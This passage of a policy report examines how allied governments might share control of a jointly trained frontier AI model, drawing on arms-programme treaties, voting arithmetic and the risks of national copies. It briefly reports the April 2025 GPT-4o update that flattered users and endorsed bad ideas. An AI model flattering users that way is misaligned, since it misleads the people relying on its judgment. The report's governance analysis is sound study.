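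At the other extreme, if all equity voted, the nine founders together would exceed the two-thirds threshold by only a third of a percentage point. If any founder with a stake larger than that margin disagreed, the others would need votes from outside the group.

The partners' real protection is therefore the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to a major decision. That means six of the nine, so the United States would need the support of five others, and any four founders could block a decision. Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan could together stop a deployment, but a group of three, such as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, could not.

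That protection appears in the body of Forethought's proposal but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission looks like an oversight, because the proposal describes the limits on US power as meaningful. But if governments signed the draft as written and only founders had bought equity, the United States could choose the training objectives, release the weights and rewrite the treaty without any ally's agreement.

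Votes by investment also don't match what some partners contribute. A country needs more than 1% of the investment to have a seat on the board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well short and the Netherlands would be borderline, even though ASML's machines give the Netherlands more leverage over the project than its money does.

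How much the partners control also depends on which decisions count as major. The draft covers constraints on the specification, but it doesn't list the training data, the scoring of answers, the filters or the choice of testers. Unless the partners established that these belonged under a listed heading, the United States could settle them alone. For example, a government could help write a rule against assisting with mass surveillance and then have no say in choosing the tests that check whether the model follows it.

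The draft also doesn't say which rule applies to withdrawing a model already in use. It makes "when to deploy a model" a major decision, so nothing is released without an agreement. If withdrawal is an ordinary decision, the United States could stop a model alone, but its partners could not, even if all eight voted together. If it is a major decision, the United States could keep a model running against everyone else's wishes. A better rule might let a minority of founders suspend a model for a few weeks and require a larger vote to keep it off.

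In practice, the draft is closer to Belfield's US-led project than it first appears, because the United States would run the project day to day and its allies would have a collective veto over a short list of decisions. That makes it more plausible that the United States would accept the draft, as Forethought intends. Forethought suggests that the other democracies first form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States as a group. They could offer money, talent and secure supplies of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more credible if governments believed that AGI was close.

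A majority owner with half the computing power within its borders might also ignore a vote it had lost. Forethought therefore proposes equipping the data centres with kill switches that every founder's leaders can reach, and encrypting the model's weights so that they can be unlocked only if six founders agree. If each founder could use the switches alone, each would have a veto over the project, and the division of votes would matter much less.

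The draft is also interim, due to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's partners got better terms when they renegotiated because the United States by then needed their cooperation to run a global network. A country that already had AGI might need its partners much less, so the smaller founders should probably not count on getting better terms later.

### How two arms programmes vote

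Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter jet together under a treaty signed in Tokyo in December 2023. The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) gives each country the same number of representatives on a Steering Committee with a rotating chair, and it doesn't weight votes by financial contribution.

The treaty requires unanimity to admit a new country, create subcommittees, amend the text or dissolve the organisation. It leaves the committee's process for all other decisions, including those about the aircraft, to a "further arrangement" between the three governments. If two of them disagree about what the treaty means, they must consult each other, and there is no court or arbitrator to go to if that fails.

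OCCAR, which manages joint arms programmes for several European states, has more detailed rules. The UK Government's *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* (2007), the text that Britain, France, Germany and Italy signed in 1998, makes unanimity the default. Four kinds of decision, including admitting members and appointing the director, need only a "reinforced qualified majority", which means that a proposal fails if ten votes oppose it. But each founder has ten votes, so each can block these decisions alone. Only a later member with fewer than ten votes could be outvoted on them when it alone objects. Of the decisions listed, a plain majority can only create or dissolve a committee.

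Both treaties protect each founding partner far better than Forethought's draft would, at least on the questions that require unanimity, but they also let fewer proposals pass. If each government had an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, unanimity would pass 51% of proposals among three countries, 41% among four and only 13% among nine. A rule that needed the United States and five of its eight partners would pass about 75%, close to the 80% that would pass if the United States decided alone. Real unanimous bodies do better because governments can bargain over a text until everyone accepts it, but bargaining takes time and gets harder with each extra member.

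OCCAR reduces the problem by letting only the countries in a programme vote on it. GCAP's agency can place contracts for something that only one or two of the countries want. Partners in a joint model could copy this for filters and separately trained versions. For example, a country that doesn't use the military version wouldn't need to vote on it. All the partners would still need to vote on the shared pre-training, because it affects every version.

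### Germany and the price of a seat

GCAP's membership dispute shows how much states care about their standing in a joint programme. France and Germany ended their partnership on a rival fighter in June 2026. The following month, Edgewing, the joint venture developing GCAP's aircraft, received a £4.6 billion contract for the project's next stage, according to Singsit's *Edgewing secures £4.6bn deal for next stage of GCAP fighter project* (2026). *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (Großwald, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signalled on October 8 that Germany could join, and that Berlin agreed to explore the idea without committing itself.

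Airbus, which would expect much of the work for its German sites, became interested later that month. Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, thought the company could join. But *Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium* (2026), from the German trade site aero.de, explained that Airbus did not want to be a junior partner. Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter* reported that Edgewing's chief executive, Marco Zoff, insisted Edgewing could take in more industrial partners without undue delay.

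Germany needs the consent of all three members, including Italy. In mid-November the Financial Times reported that Italy opposed German participation, and the Japanese news agency Jiji relayed the story in *Italy Opposes Germany's Participation in GCAP* (2026). Italy strongly denied it and said it fully backed German membership, according to *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program* (Kington, 2026). *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the Italian government had proposed observer status for Germany and presented it as a faster route to full membership.

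The question was still open at the end of November. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, repeated his interest at a meeting in Rome with Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who welcomed it. They agreed that their defence ministers would hold talks soon, with industry present. According to Jiji's account of the meeting, *Italian PM Welcomes Germany's Consideration to Join GCAP* (2026), Germany is also exploring a fighter with Sweden.

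Joining GCAP also faces opposition in Germany. Satam (2026), in *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP*, reports that the works council at Airbus's Manching site rejected joining and wants a national fighter that foreign partners could join later. The governing CDU's parliamentary specialist on the air force prefers a project with Spain and Sweden. Government officials had already warned in internal communications that Germany might end up with a subordinate industrial role.

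This is some evidence that states hesitate to pay for a programme they won't help to control. It is weaker evidence about votes, because the German critics mostly worry about who designs and builds the aircraft. Full membership would give Germany equal representation on the Steering Committee and a veto over amendments, but Airbus could still end up as a junior partner.

The dispute also shows why existing members might hesitate to admit more. Under GCAP's treaty, a fourth country would get the same veto over amendments and further members as the first three. Forethought's draft avoids this by keeping the number of founders at nine, so later members can add money and votes without changing how many founders must agree. Countries that join late might reasonably object to paying on those terms.

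### Whether voting is too slow

The usual objection to all these arrangements is that governments cannot vote quickly enough. OCCAR's Board of Supervisors, made up of defence ministers or their delegates, meets twice a year, although any member can call an extra meeting. If members take a dispute to arbitration, the tribunal has six months to rule and can extend that by five, and an AI company might release several models in that time.

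Some settings need to be changed quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company changed the model's standing instructions within about three days, then took roughly another day to restore the previous version. A dangerous fault could leave less time. If users found a way to get the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the operator would want to block it within hours, before the partners could vote.

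Supporters of voting reply that the partners needn't vote on such things. Arms programmes already work this way. OCCAR's board can delegate many of its functions to committees, and its programme divisions run daily work with "the greatest possible degree of autonomy". GCAP's agency places the contracts, turns the governments' requirements into technical ones and goes back to the Steering Committee when it can't meet one. Abecassis and colleagues similarly ask for autonomous leaders under the members' oversight.

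The GPT-4o case supports this reply. OpenAI's main remedy was to restore a version it had already approved, which required no new decision about how the model should behave. A joint programme could give its staff standing permission to restore an approved version, tighten a filter or suspend the service, as long as they told the members at once. The board would confirm or reverse the change within, say, two weeks. Loosening a restriction or adopting a new training objective would need a vote first.

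This would handle most emergencies, but a stricter setting isn't always safer. A filter that blocks questions about toxins may also block questions from a hospital treating a poisoning, and suspending the service could leave a partner's power grid or air defences without a system they rely on. Staff from one country might also be quick to call a use an emergency if their own government disliked it. Mixing nationalities among the staff would help. GCAP's treaty spreads the senior posts among the three countries and forbids governments from trying to influence the agency's staff.

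A harder problem is that the staff who choose thousands of example answers and decide which to reward may shape a model more than the board that approved its specification. The board might find out only after training that its staff had understood the specification differently.

The case for waiting for a vote is much stronger when the partners can't undo the decision. A programme can reverse a filter change in minutes but cannot recall released weights, so it would usually be worth delaying a release for a few weeks to debate it. A rival's progress might make that delay harmful. Even then, the partners could decide in advance how long a release vote may take and what happens if they miss the deadline.

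## The view that each partner should control its own copy

Whether a lead government decides or the partners vote, a country can end up with safety settings it opposed. Supporters of national copies want to avoid this by letting each partner post-train its own copy of the shared model.

Supporters of this view point to differences between the partners' laws. Britain and Australia belong to the treaties that ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, while the United States has joined neither. A request for help planning a minefield could therefore be lawful from an American officer and unlawful from a British one. Armed forces also have their own rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force. Civilian law varies too. The Netherlands and Poland are both founders of EFAI, but a Dutch doctor may, under strict conditions, end the life of a patient who asks for it, while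 a Polish doctor who did so would commit a crime. Separate filters on a shared service could handle some of these differences, though whoever ran the service could change the filters.

National copies would also help a country at war that urgently needs to loosen a setting. In a programme that decides by vote, the partners would probably have to approve the change first. Suppose the country's navy captures an enemy's malicious software and the model refuses to analyse it because the request looks like hacking. The government would want the setting changed that day, but partners at peace might see no urgency or prefer not to get involved.

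Supporters add that a country doesn't really own a system that others can alter or withdraw. Britain made a similar argument when it demanded operational sovereignty over its F-35s. The argument gained force in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). The US later lifted the order. A government with its own copy of the weights could have kept using the model, at least until it needed the next version.

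### Who wants national copies

Advocates of sovereign AI want their countries to run important AI systems under their own laws. The think tank Chatham House considers national security a pressing reason for most countries to invest in AI at home. Some advocates want a wholly national model. In June 2026 the British company Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, the arms maker BAE and others to build one called Lumen Sovereign, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*.

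Japan, Germany and Saudi Arabia have announced plans for national models. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, is sympathetic to doubts about such plans. The taskforce decided that a British model, or "BritGPT", would be a poor use of public money. But the essay warns that sceptics may sound like the World Bank, which doubted South Korea's plans for a steel industry that went on to succeed. A copy of a jointly trained model is a cheaper option for countries that can't afford a frontier model of their own.

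A second group of supporters would share the cost of pre-training and leave the rest to each country. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI site that draws on the Oxford blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries could share the expensive training, then each run as many copies as it needs and keep control of sensitive uses. National post-training goes further, because each country would also modify the model itself.

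*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a plan for a company based on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with American firms. Countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea would each choose a company or public lab to take part. These companies and labs would pre-train models together, pool computing power and sell access through a single interface. Each would also adapt the models to its own country's language, culture and data, and run them in local data centres. The paper compares them to airlines, since a Spanish or Japanese AI company would own and deploy its own post-trained models much as Iberia and Japan Airlines own and fly their aircraft.

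The comparison leaves out an important safeguard. An airline needs regulators' approval to make significant changes to a certified aircraft, such as redesigning its wings. A national AI company that retrains a model is also changing its design. An appendix to the paper suggests something like a regulator, a national commission that would require independent audits of robustness, bias and misuse risk, paid for by a small charge on revenue. But the paper leaves each country to decide whether to adopt this arrangement, and some commissions could be much stricter than others.

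*Airbus for AI* does not promise to publish the weights. It argues that open source is a way of producing software, not a business model, and it wants the company to earn money from its products. At most, it suggests that regulators might link the returns a national AI utility earns on new investment to open-weight releases or independent audits.

Two months later one of its authors, Joshua Tan, went further in the Taipei Times (2025). He and Jacob Taylor of the Brookings Institution called for a joint lab that would make a family of open-source base models freely available. They estimated that national labs and companies could then move up to 70% of their pre-training money into post-training, distribution and particular uses. Their example of international cooperation was Apertus, an open Swiss model that computing centres and cloud companies in several countries run for the public.

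Publishing the weights would guarantee every partner a copy, but it would also make the model available to everyone else. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but warns that some dependence remains. A published joint model would therefore also help countries that never joined, which may make governments less willing to fund it.

Project Tapestry combines shared training with national versions, and work on it has begun. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, gathered about 30 researchers and partners in Paris in May 2026 to plan it. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, the system would work like this:

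1. The consortium trains a shared base model.
2. Each participant trains the model further on its own data, which never leaves its control.
3. Participants can send back the changes to the weights.
4. Reviewers check these changes and combine them into a new base, which everyone receives.
5. Each participant does its own post-training, safety work and deployment, and the cycle repeats.

The AI Alliance promises in *Project Tapestry*, its invitation to join, that a participant's own alignment choices will never enter the shared base. Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, wants the technical design to protect participants from having things "yanked" because "somebody changed their business model".

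But someone still has to decide what enters the base. A careless or hostile participant could send an update that makes it worse for everyone, so the planners want maintainers who can review updates and remove them later. The participants would have to appoint those maintainers, so they would again have to choose between a lead and a vote. The project is at an early stage. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UNGA Week* (2026) announced its first technical milestones in October, and the organisers expect the first national models in 2027.

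### The AUKUS trials

Australia, Britain and the United States have already exchanged and retrained AI models on a small scale under AUKUS, their security partnership, whose second "pillar" covers advanced military technology. In April 2023, 70 people from the three countries took part in a trial in England to detect and track military targets, according to EX2's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) reports that the teams retrained models while the drones carrying them were in flight and exchanged models for use on one another's drones, both for the first time. Defence Connect's *UK hosts first AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* quotes a senior Australian official, Hugh Jeffrey, who saw the teams add new targets to the models and immediately share the updates.

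The three countries have continued this work:

- In late 2023, British algorithms processed data on American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time, as the UK Government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023) reported.
- In 2024, drones from all three countries flew together at an American-hosted exercise. A joint team retrained AI models and put them on the drones, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*.
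- In July 2025, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used jointly developed algorithms to search for submarines. The Royal Australian Air Force notes that Britain's P-8s have not yet received them.
- In March 2026, soldiers on Salisbury Plain launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. An Australian defence scientist said the partners could retrain models in the field and exchange them quickly through common standards, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026).

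The partners are extending the approach to underwater drones. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) explains that each country will develop its own payloads, which the others can buy and fit to their drones, and that deliveries will begin in 2027. Much of the other work is classified.

These trials support the claim that partners can share models without giving up control of their own equipment, and can update those models far faster than a committee could meet. But the models in the trials recognise vehicles and submarines and can't explain how to make a nerve agent, so the trials provide little evidence about the hardest safety settings of a frontier model. Fast sharing is also dangerous because if one country mislabels a bus as a troop carrier, the others' drones may soon make the same mistake. The official announcements don't specify who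 had to approve an update before another country used it.

Copies can also diverge by accident. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that if partners share data unevenly, their systems may behave differently under the same conditions, which would erode trust between them. This would probably be harder for a coalition of seven to manage than it is for three close allies.

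### More copies, more chances of a mistake

Suppose that each of n governments holds a copy of the model, and that each independently has a 10% chance of loosening a dangerous setting, such as the refusal to help design a pathogen. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 10% for one holder, 34% for four and 52% for seven.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several people, none of them selfish or biased towards acting, can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, one person with a wrongly positive estimate is enough to cause the harm. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error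 below zero, a single person has about a 16% chance of wrongly acting, while the chance that at least one person in a group of four does so is about 50%.

The simple formula assumes that the holders judge independently. Real partners would share test results and intelligence, so their judgments would be correlated. If, for example, they all made the same judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, the risk would grow more slowly with each extra holder. Shared norms could also reduce each holder's chance of loosening the setting, say from 10% to 3%.

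| Holders | Independent, 10% each | Same judgment half the time, 10% each | Independent, 3% each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 34% | 22% | 11% |
| 7 | 52% | 31% | 19% |
| 9 | 61% | 36% | 24% |

Norms would have to cut the risk from each of seven independent holders to about 1.5% to make the group as safe as a single holder at 10%. Correlated judgment also has a drawback, because holders who think alike make mistakes together. In the table's middle case, there is a 5% chance that all seven loosen the setting at once, which would almost never happen if they judged independently.

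The formula also uses the same chance of error for every holder. If six holders had a 2% chance and the seventh had a 40% chance, the chance of at least one error would be 47%, almost as high as with seven holders at 10% each. So who gets a copy may matter more than how many copies there are.

Bostrom and his co-authors also assume that everyone wants what is best for the group. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that the argument doesn't follow without this assumption. Governments often have different aims. One might loosen a limit on hacking because it would gain an advantage while other countries suffered the harm. Sharing evidence corrects honest mistakes, but it wouldn't change that government's mind.

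The essay argues that society already discourages people from acting alone, and that many who did so, such as Harriet Tubman, did a lot of good. A partner with its own copy could likewise keep a refusal that a majority wanted to drop, but its restraint wouldn't make anyone else's copy safer. The essay also calls for particular caution in sharing weapons technology. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, agrees that negotiations and institutions usually keep the problem under control. Armstrong expects them to do worse with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories.

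Supporters of national copies can use the same arithmetic to argue against unanimous voting. If seven governments each had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a useful change, at least one would block it 52% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues find that majority voting does well in their model because one extreme judgment can't decide the outcome. If seven voters each had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority would wrongly loosen a setting only about 0.3% of the time. This is a strong argument for deciding the most dangerous settings together, although the 0.3% figure would be considerably higher if the voters' errors were correlated.

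The case for joint control is weaker for settings that mostly affect the country that chooses them. If Italy adopted a lax privacy filter, Italians would bear most of the harm, but if it let its copy help design a pathogen, the disease could spread to other countries.

### A common minimum

Supporters of national copies can accept a short list of settings that every copy must keep. The list might require each copy to refuse to help make biological or chemical weapons, not to attack the partners' networks, and to let humans shut it down. Each country could decide for itself about landmines, euthanasia or privacy. The countries would still need a lead partner or a vote to write and amend the list, but they would have far less to agree on.

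The wording would have to be precise. The UK Government says that AUKUS partners develop AI in a way that ensures "context-appropriate meaningful human control". All three countries can accept that phrase because each can judge for itself what the context requires.

Even a precise list would need enforcement. Retraining can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it, so the partners would need to agree on tests and pass marks, and each country would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed its copy. Someone outside that country would have to check the results, including those for secret military versions, and many defence ministries would resist that. Project Tapestry has begun to consider such problems. Its technical website, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, assigns work groups to develop certification and "safety-preservation constraints".

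The partners could also build part of the minimum into the shared model. If they left the most dangerous virus research out of the pre-training data, a country would have to add that knowledge to its own copy, which is harder than removing a refusal. A determined government with its own virologists could still do it.

None of this would bind outsiders if the partners published the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licences prohibited it. It recommends opening models only after developers have shown that the risks are manageable.

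The most useful penalty the partners could impose on one another would probably be to withhold the next shared base model, since an old copy soon loses much of its value. The threat would be weaker against the Netherlands, because the others need its chipmaking machines.

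## Does dividing the work decide who sets the training objectives?

If one partner employs most of the engineers who turn a joint model's specification into rewards, that partner may end up deciding how the model behaves, even though the others voted on the specification. If the work is split evenly, the partners may be unable to decide anything. The fighter jet project that France, Germany and Spain abandoned in June 2026 is relevant to both risks, because its partners had equal shares and a named leader but spent years disagreeing about what the leader could do.

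### FCAS, from launch to collapse

President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. Its new fighter would replace French Rafales and German and Spanish Eurofighters by about 2040. It would fly with drones and share data through a network called the combat cloud. *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed* (Müller and Issel, 2026) gives a recent cost estimate of €80 billion to €100 billion.

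The governments divided the work into seven packages, or "pillars". Archambault (2026), in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, a post-mortem for the German think tank DGAP, lists the companies responsible:

| Pillar | Lead | Other main contractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter | Dassault (France) | Airbus Germany, Airbus Spain |
| Engine | Safran (France) for design, MTU (Germany) for services | ITP Aero (Spain) |
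| Drones | Airbus Germany | MBDA (France), SATNUS (Spain) |
| Combat cloud | Airbus Germany | Thales (France), Indra (Spain) |
| Sensors | Indra (Spain) | Thales (France), FCMS (Germany) |
| Simulation | None listed | Dassault, Airbus Germany, Indra |
| Stealth | None listed | Dassault, Airbus Germany, Airbus Spain |

An overall plan, "Item Zero", set common objectives so that the pieces would fit together. All seven pillars also had to move from one phase to the next at the same time, so a dispute over the fighter eventually halted work on the sensors.

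When Spain joined, each country was to do a third of the work, and the companies had to renegotiate what they had already agreed. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain on the fighter, so it had two-thirds of the work under a French lead. The governments launched the next phases in May 2021, but Dassault and Airbus could not agree on terms. Jennings reports in *FCAS/SCAF stalls as industry fails to agree on Phase 1B terms* that in March 2022 Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, disclosed that he had pulled his engineers off the programme until there was a contract.

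According to RUSI's *FCAS*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, political leaders had to intervene over workshare and access to the companies' existing intellectual property. That December, Dassault Aviation announced a deal for a €3.2 billion phase of studies and technology development. The companies never signed the contract for the next phase, in which they would have built a flying demonstrator.

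Trappier complained that Dassault had responsibility without authority. In April 2025 he told France's National Assembly that Dassault had one-third of the weight on the fighter and Airbus two-thirds. He could not give each task to the company best able to do it, and had to negotiate constantly. He blamed the delays on "geographic return", the rule that each country gets work in proportion to what it pays. He also argued that unless one firm runs the whole project, nobody deals with the problems that arise where one company's part meets another's.

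According to Tran's *Coalition of the Unwilling* (2026), Dassault was willing to accept equal thirds but insisted on choosing the subcontractors. Trappier's model was Neuron, a stealth drone that Dassault developed with companies from five other countries. France paid 51% and led the project, and every country got some work, but there was no strict quota. But Neuron was a single prototype, so the companies didn't have decades of production and export income to fight over.

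Airbus had publicly accepted Dassault as leader of the fighter but wanted its share of the work. Michael Schoellhorn, who runs Airbus's defence business, said in June 2025 that the partners should "go back to what was agreed upon" (University of Montpellier, *Delays Surrounding the Aircraft of the Future*). His colleague Jean-Brice Dumont had told French deputies in February that cooperation often stalls because neither states nor companies make concessions (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2025). Dumont also pointed out that the jointly built Eurofighter had reached much higher volumes than Dassault's Rafale.

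This stemmed from a dispute about knowledge. Fiott (2026), of the Brussels research centre CSDS, describes a French fear that Airbus and Germany had joined only to acquire the technology to build fighters alone later. Airbus and Germany thought Dassault wanted German money without giving up any control or developing technology in common. Airbus hoped to learn the reasons for design choices, which Tran calls the "know why", as well as the choices themselves. A government that joined a model project to build up its own AI industry would want this kind of knowledge too, and the partner with the best training team would have the same reason as the French to withhold it.

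The best-known claim about the dispute, that France wanted 80% of the work, came from the German defence publication hartpunkt, which relied on unnamed sources. Shephard Media's *France pushes for 80% workshare as FCAS programme nears critical development stage* attributes the demand to the French government and applies it to the whole programme, while Archambault attributes it to Dassault and discusses it in connection with the fighter. Tran's *How to Manage the New Fighter Project* (2025) reports that Trappier denied it on July 22, 2025. The figure is therefore unconfirmed, and it isn't clear what it was 80% of. The claim still did damage by strengthening a German belief that Dassault had never accepted equal thirds.

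The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither capability. French officials say these requirements were known from the start, and Fiott calls Germany's later objection an about-face because the partners had previously agreed on common requirements. But in September 2025 Trappier told a parliamentary committee that the partners still had not agreed on the fighter's size. Early in 2026 Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said he was open to building two fighters. Trappier replied that France did not support the idea, according to FlightGlobal (2026).

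Mediation failed over the winter and again in April. On June 8, 2026, officials in Berlin and Paris confirmed that Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had given up on the joint fighter (Tamsut, 2026, *Germany, France scrap joint fighter jet program*). Macron's office said the German authorities did not think they could put more pressure on the companies.

Both governments promised to keep developing the combat cloud. In July Macron said that this and other remaining projects were still progressing (Loeve and Mackenzie, 2026). Archambault doubts that much can continue, because the existing contracts have expired or soon will, and any new work would need new objectives and possibly new teams. Three days after the collapse, Airbus and twelve other German and Spanish companies formed a group called Team Gen 6 to continue work on a fighter (Janes, 2026). Airbus has also looked at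 joining the British, Italian and Japanese programme. Trappier told French senators that Dassault could build a "Super Rafale" and would cooperate again under rules "accepted from the start" (Loeve and Hepher, in *France's Dassault open to cooperation after fighter programme collapse*).

### Who had power in FCAS

The division of work had little effect on who controlled the project. Airbus had two-thirds of the work on the fighter but did not get access to Dassault's design knowledge, and Dassault could not choose its suppliers even though it had the title of leader. Each company could, however, stop the project by withholding its work or its signature.

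Dassault could use that power more freely because it had an alternative to the joint project. In the 1980s France left the project that became the Eurofighter, after disputes over leadership and its need for a smaller aircraft that could fly from carriers, and Dassault built the Rafale instead. Trappier says the company could design the next fighter with French partners too, though he admits France may not have the money. Germany has more money, but RUSI notes that it has not developed its own fighter since 1945. In a joint AI programme, a partner that already had a good model and an experienced training team would be in Dassault's position, and even if the other partners outvoted it, they could not make its engineers explain their methods.

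That is evidence that the work matters more than the votes. Archambault's account instead supports the view that the main failure was political. After nine years, the governments still had not agreed on what the aircraft was for. Germany did not want a carrier jet, and Dassault's skill could not change that. Fiott adds that nobody had the authority to arbitrate, so disputes went up to the president and the chancellor. If the governments had fixed the requirements early and appointed an arbitrator, the companies might have had much less to fight about.

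Work on the engine went better. Safran and MTU set up an equal joint venture early, with MTU responsible for the front of the engine and Safran for the rear. Both companies were used to joint ventures, and the plan assigned most decisions in advance. Spain's ITP Aero, which joined later, got some parts to make but no ownership or role in governance. Archambault thinks this kind of delegation suits systems that divide easily into components, and that the design of a whole aircraft doesn't divide easily.

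### The Eurofighter's orders and workshares

The Eurofighter shows that governments can share work on a fighter aircraft, despite the problems with FCAS. Its four governments tied each country's share of production to the number of aircraft it planned to buy. After the Cold War ended, all four cut their plans. Germany cut the most, from 250 aircraft to 140, but did not want its factories to lose work in proportion.

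| Country | Original plan | Original share of work | Share implied by orders after the cuts | Final plan | Final share of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 250 | 33% | 40% | 232 | 37% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 24% | 180 | 29% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 21% | 121 | 20% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 15% | 87 | 14% |

In January 1996 the partners settled the argument by having Germany buy 40 more aircraft. The rule was meant to base each partner's share of the work on its orders, but Germany ended up raising its order to fit its share of the work.

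Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2011 that the country expected to pay £20.2 billion to develop and produce its Eurofighters, £3.5 billion more than it had first approved, and to get 160 aircraft instead of 232. The cost per aircraft had therefore risen by about 75%. The auditors criticised over-optimistic planning and inefficient arrangements between the partners, but did not estimate how much dividing the work had added to the cost. The division may not explain the whole increase, because spreading the original £16.7 billion over 160 aircraft would by itself have raised the unit cost by 45%. However, the total cost also rose, even though buying fewer aircraft should have reduced it.

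Defence economists sometimes use a rule of thumb that the total cost of developing a weapon jointly rises with the square root of the number of partners. With four partners, the project costs twice as much as a national one, but each partner pays half what it would have paid alone. If this is roughly right, governments can waste a lot of money on sharing work and still each spend less than they would alone.

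The companies have built more than 600 Eurofighters, and Germany ordered another 20 in October 2025. The project had an advantage over FCAS because the partner that most wanted to lead had already left, and the remaining four wanted fairly similar aircraft.

In the Eurofighter programme too, a larger share of the work did not automatically bring a larger say. The four governments made the main decisions about the aircraft by consensus, so Spain, with 14% of the production work, could block a change as effectively as Britain, with 37%. Workshare mostly brought jobs, factories and experience. This arrangement worked partly because a government could specify a radar's range or an aircraft's top speed and then measure whether the contractor had provided it. It is much harder to check a model's behaviour against a specification.

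### Dividing up the training of a model

A joint model would divide into work packages too, though they would be stages more than parts:

| Work package | What the partner in charge decides | How far others could correct it later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | What the model reads, and which knowledge to leave out | Partly. Later training can discourage the use of knowledge more easily than it can supply what is missing. |
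| Pre-training | The model's design and size, and when to stop | Very little, because repeating it costs too much |
| Post-training | Example answers, instructions for graders, and rewards | Other partners could retrain the model if they had the weights and the skill. |
| Filters | Which requests and answers the service blocks | Easily, but a filter cannot make a model answer something it refuses |
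| Evaluation | Which tests count, and what a failure looks like | Others can run their own tests if they have access |
| Serving | Standing instructions, logs, and which version customers get | Easily, if another partner can also run the model |

Suppose all the partners vote for a rule that the model should help defend computer networks but refuse to help attack them. A navy asks the model to analyse captured malware and explain how it breaks in. The rule doesn't make clear whether that is defence or attack, so the post-training team has to decide, usually by writing instructions for the people or models that grade answers.

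The formula from the start of the report shows how much those instructions can matter. Training raises the average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model. With the usual measure of drift, the ideal result multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. Say the starting model refuses the navy's request half the time and β is 0.5. If the graders give a refusal one point more than a helpful answer, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up refusing 88% of the time. If another team reads the same rule and gives the helpful answer the extra point, the model refuses 12% of the time. Real training only approximates these figures. Both teams could honestly say they had followed the specification.

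The partner that post-trains the model need not do most of the work. In 2022 OpenAI post-trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using ratings and examples from about 40 contractors and less than 2% of the computing that pre-training had taken. People preferred answers from a post-trained version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original with 175 billion. Developers now spend a much larger share of their computing on post-training, but the example still shows that a partner's share of the budget could be a poor predictor of its influence on the model's behaviour.

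A case from 2025 is closer to a joint programme. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model, which avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity, an American company, retrained it on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 of those subjects and published a version that answered questions about them. Perplexity was able to change the model's behaviour even though DeepSeek had done nearly all of the expensive work. At least for refusals, the last partner to train a model seems to have the most influence.

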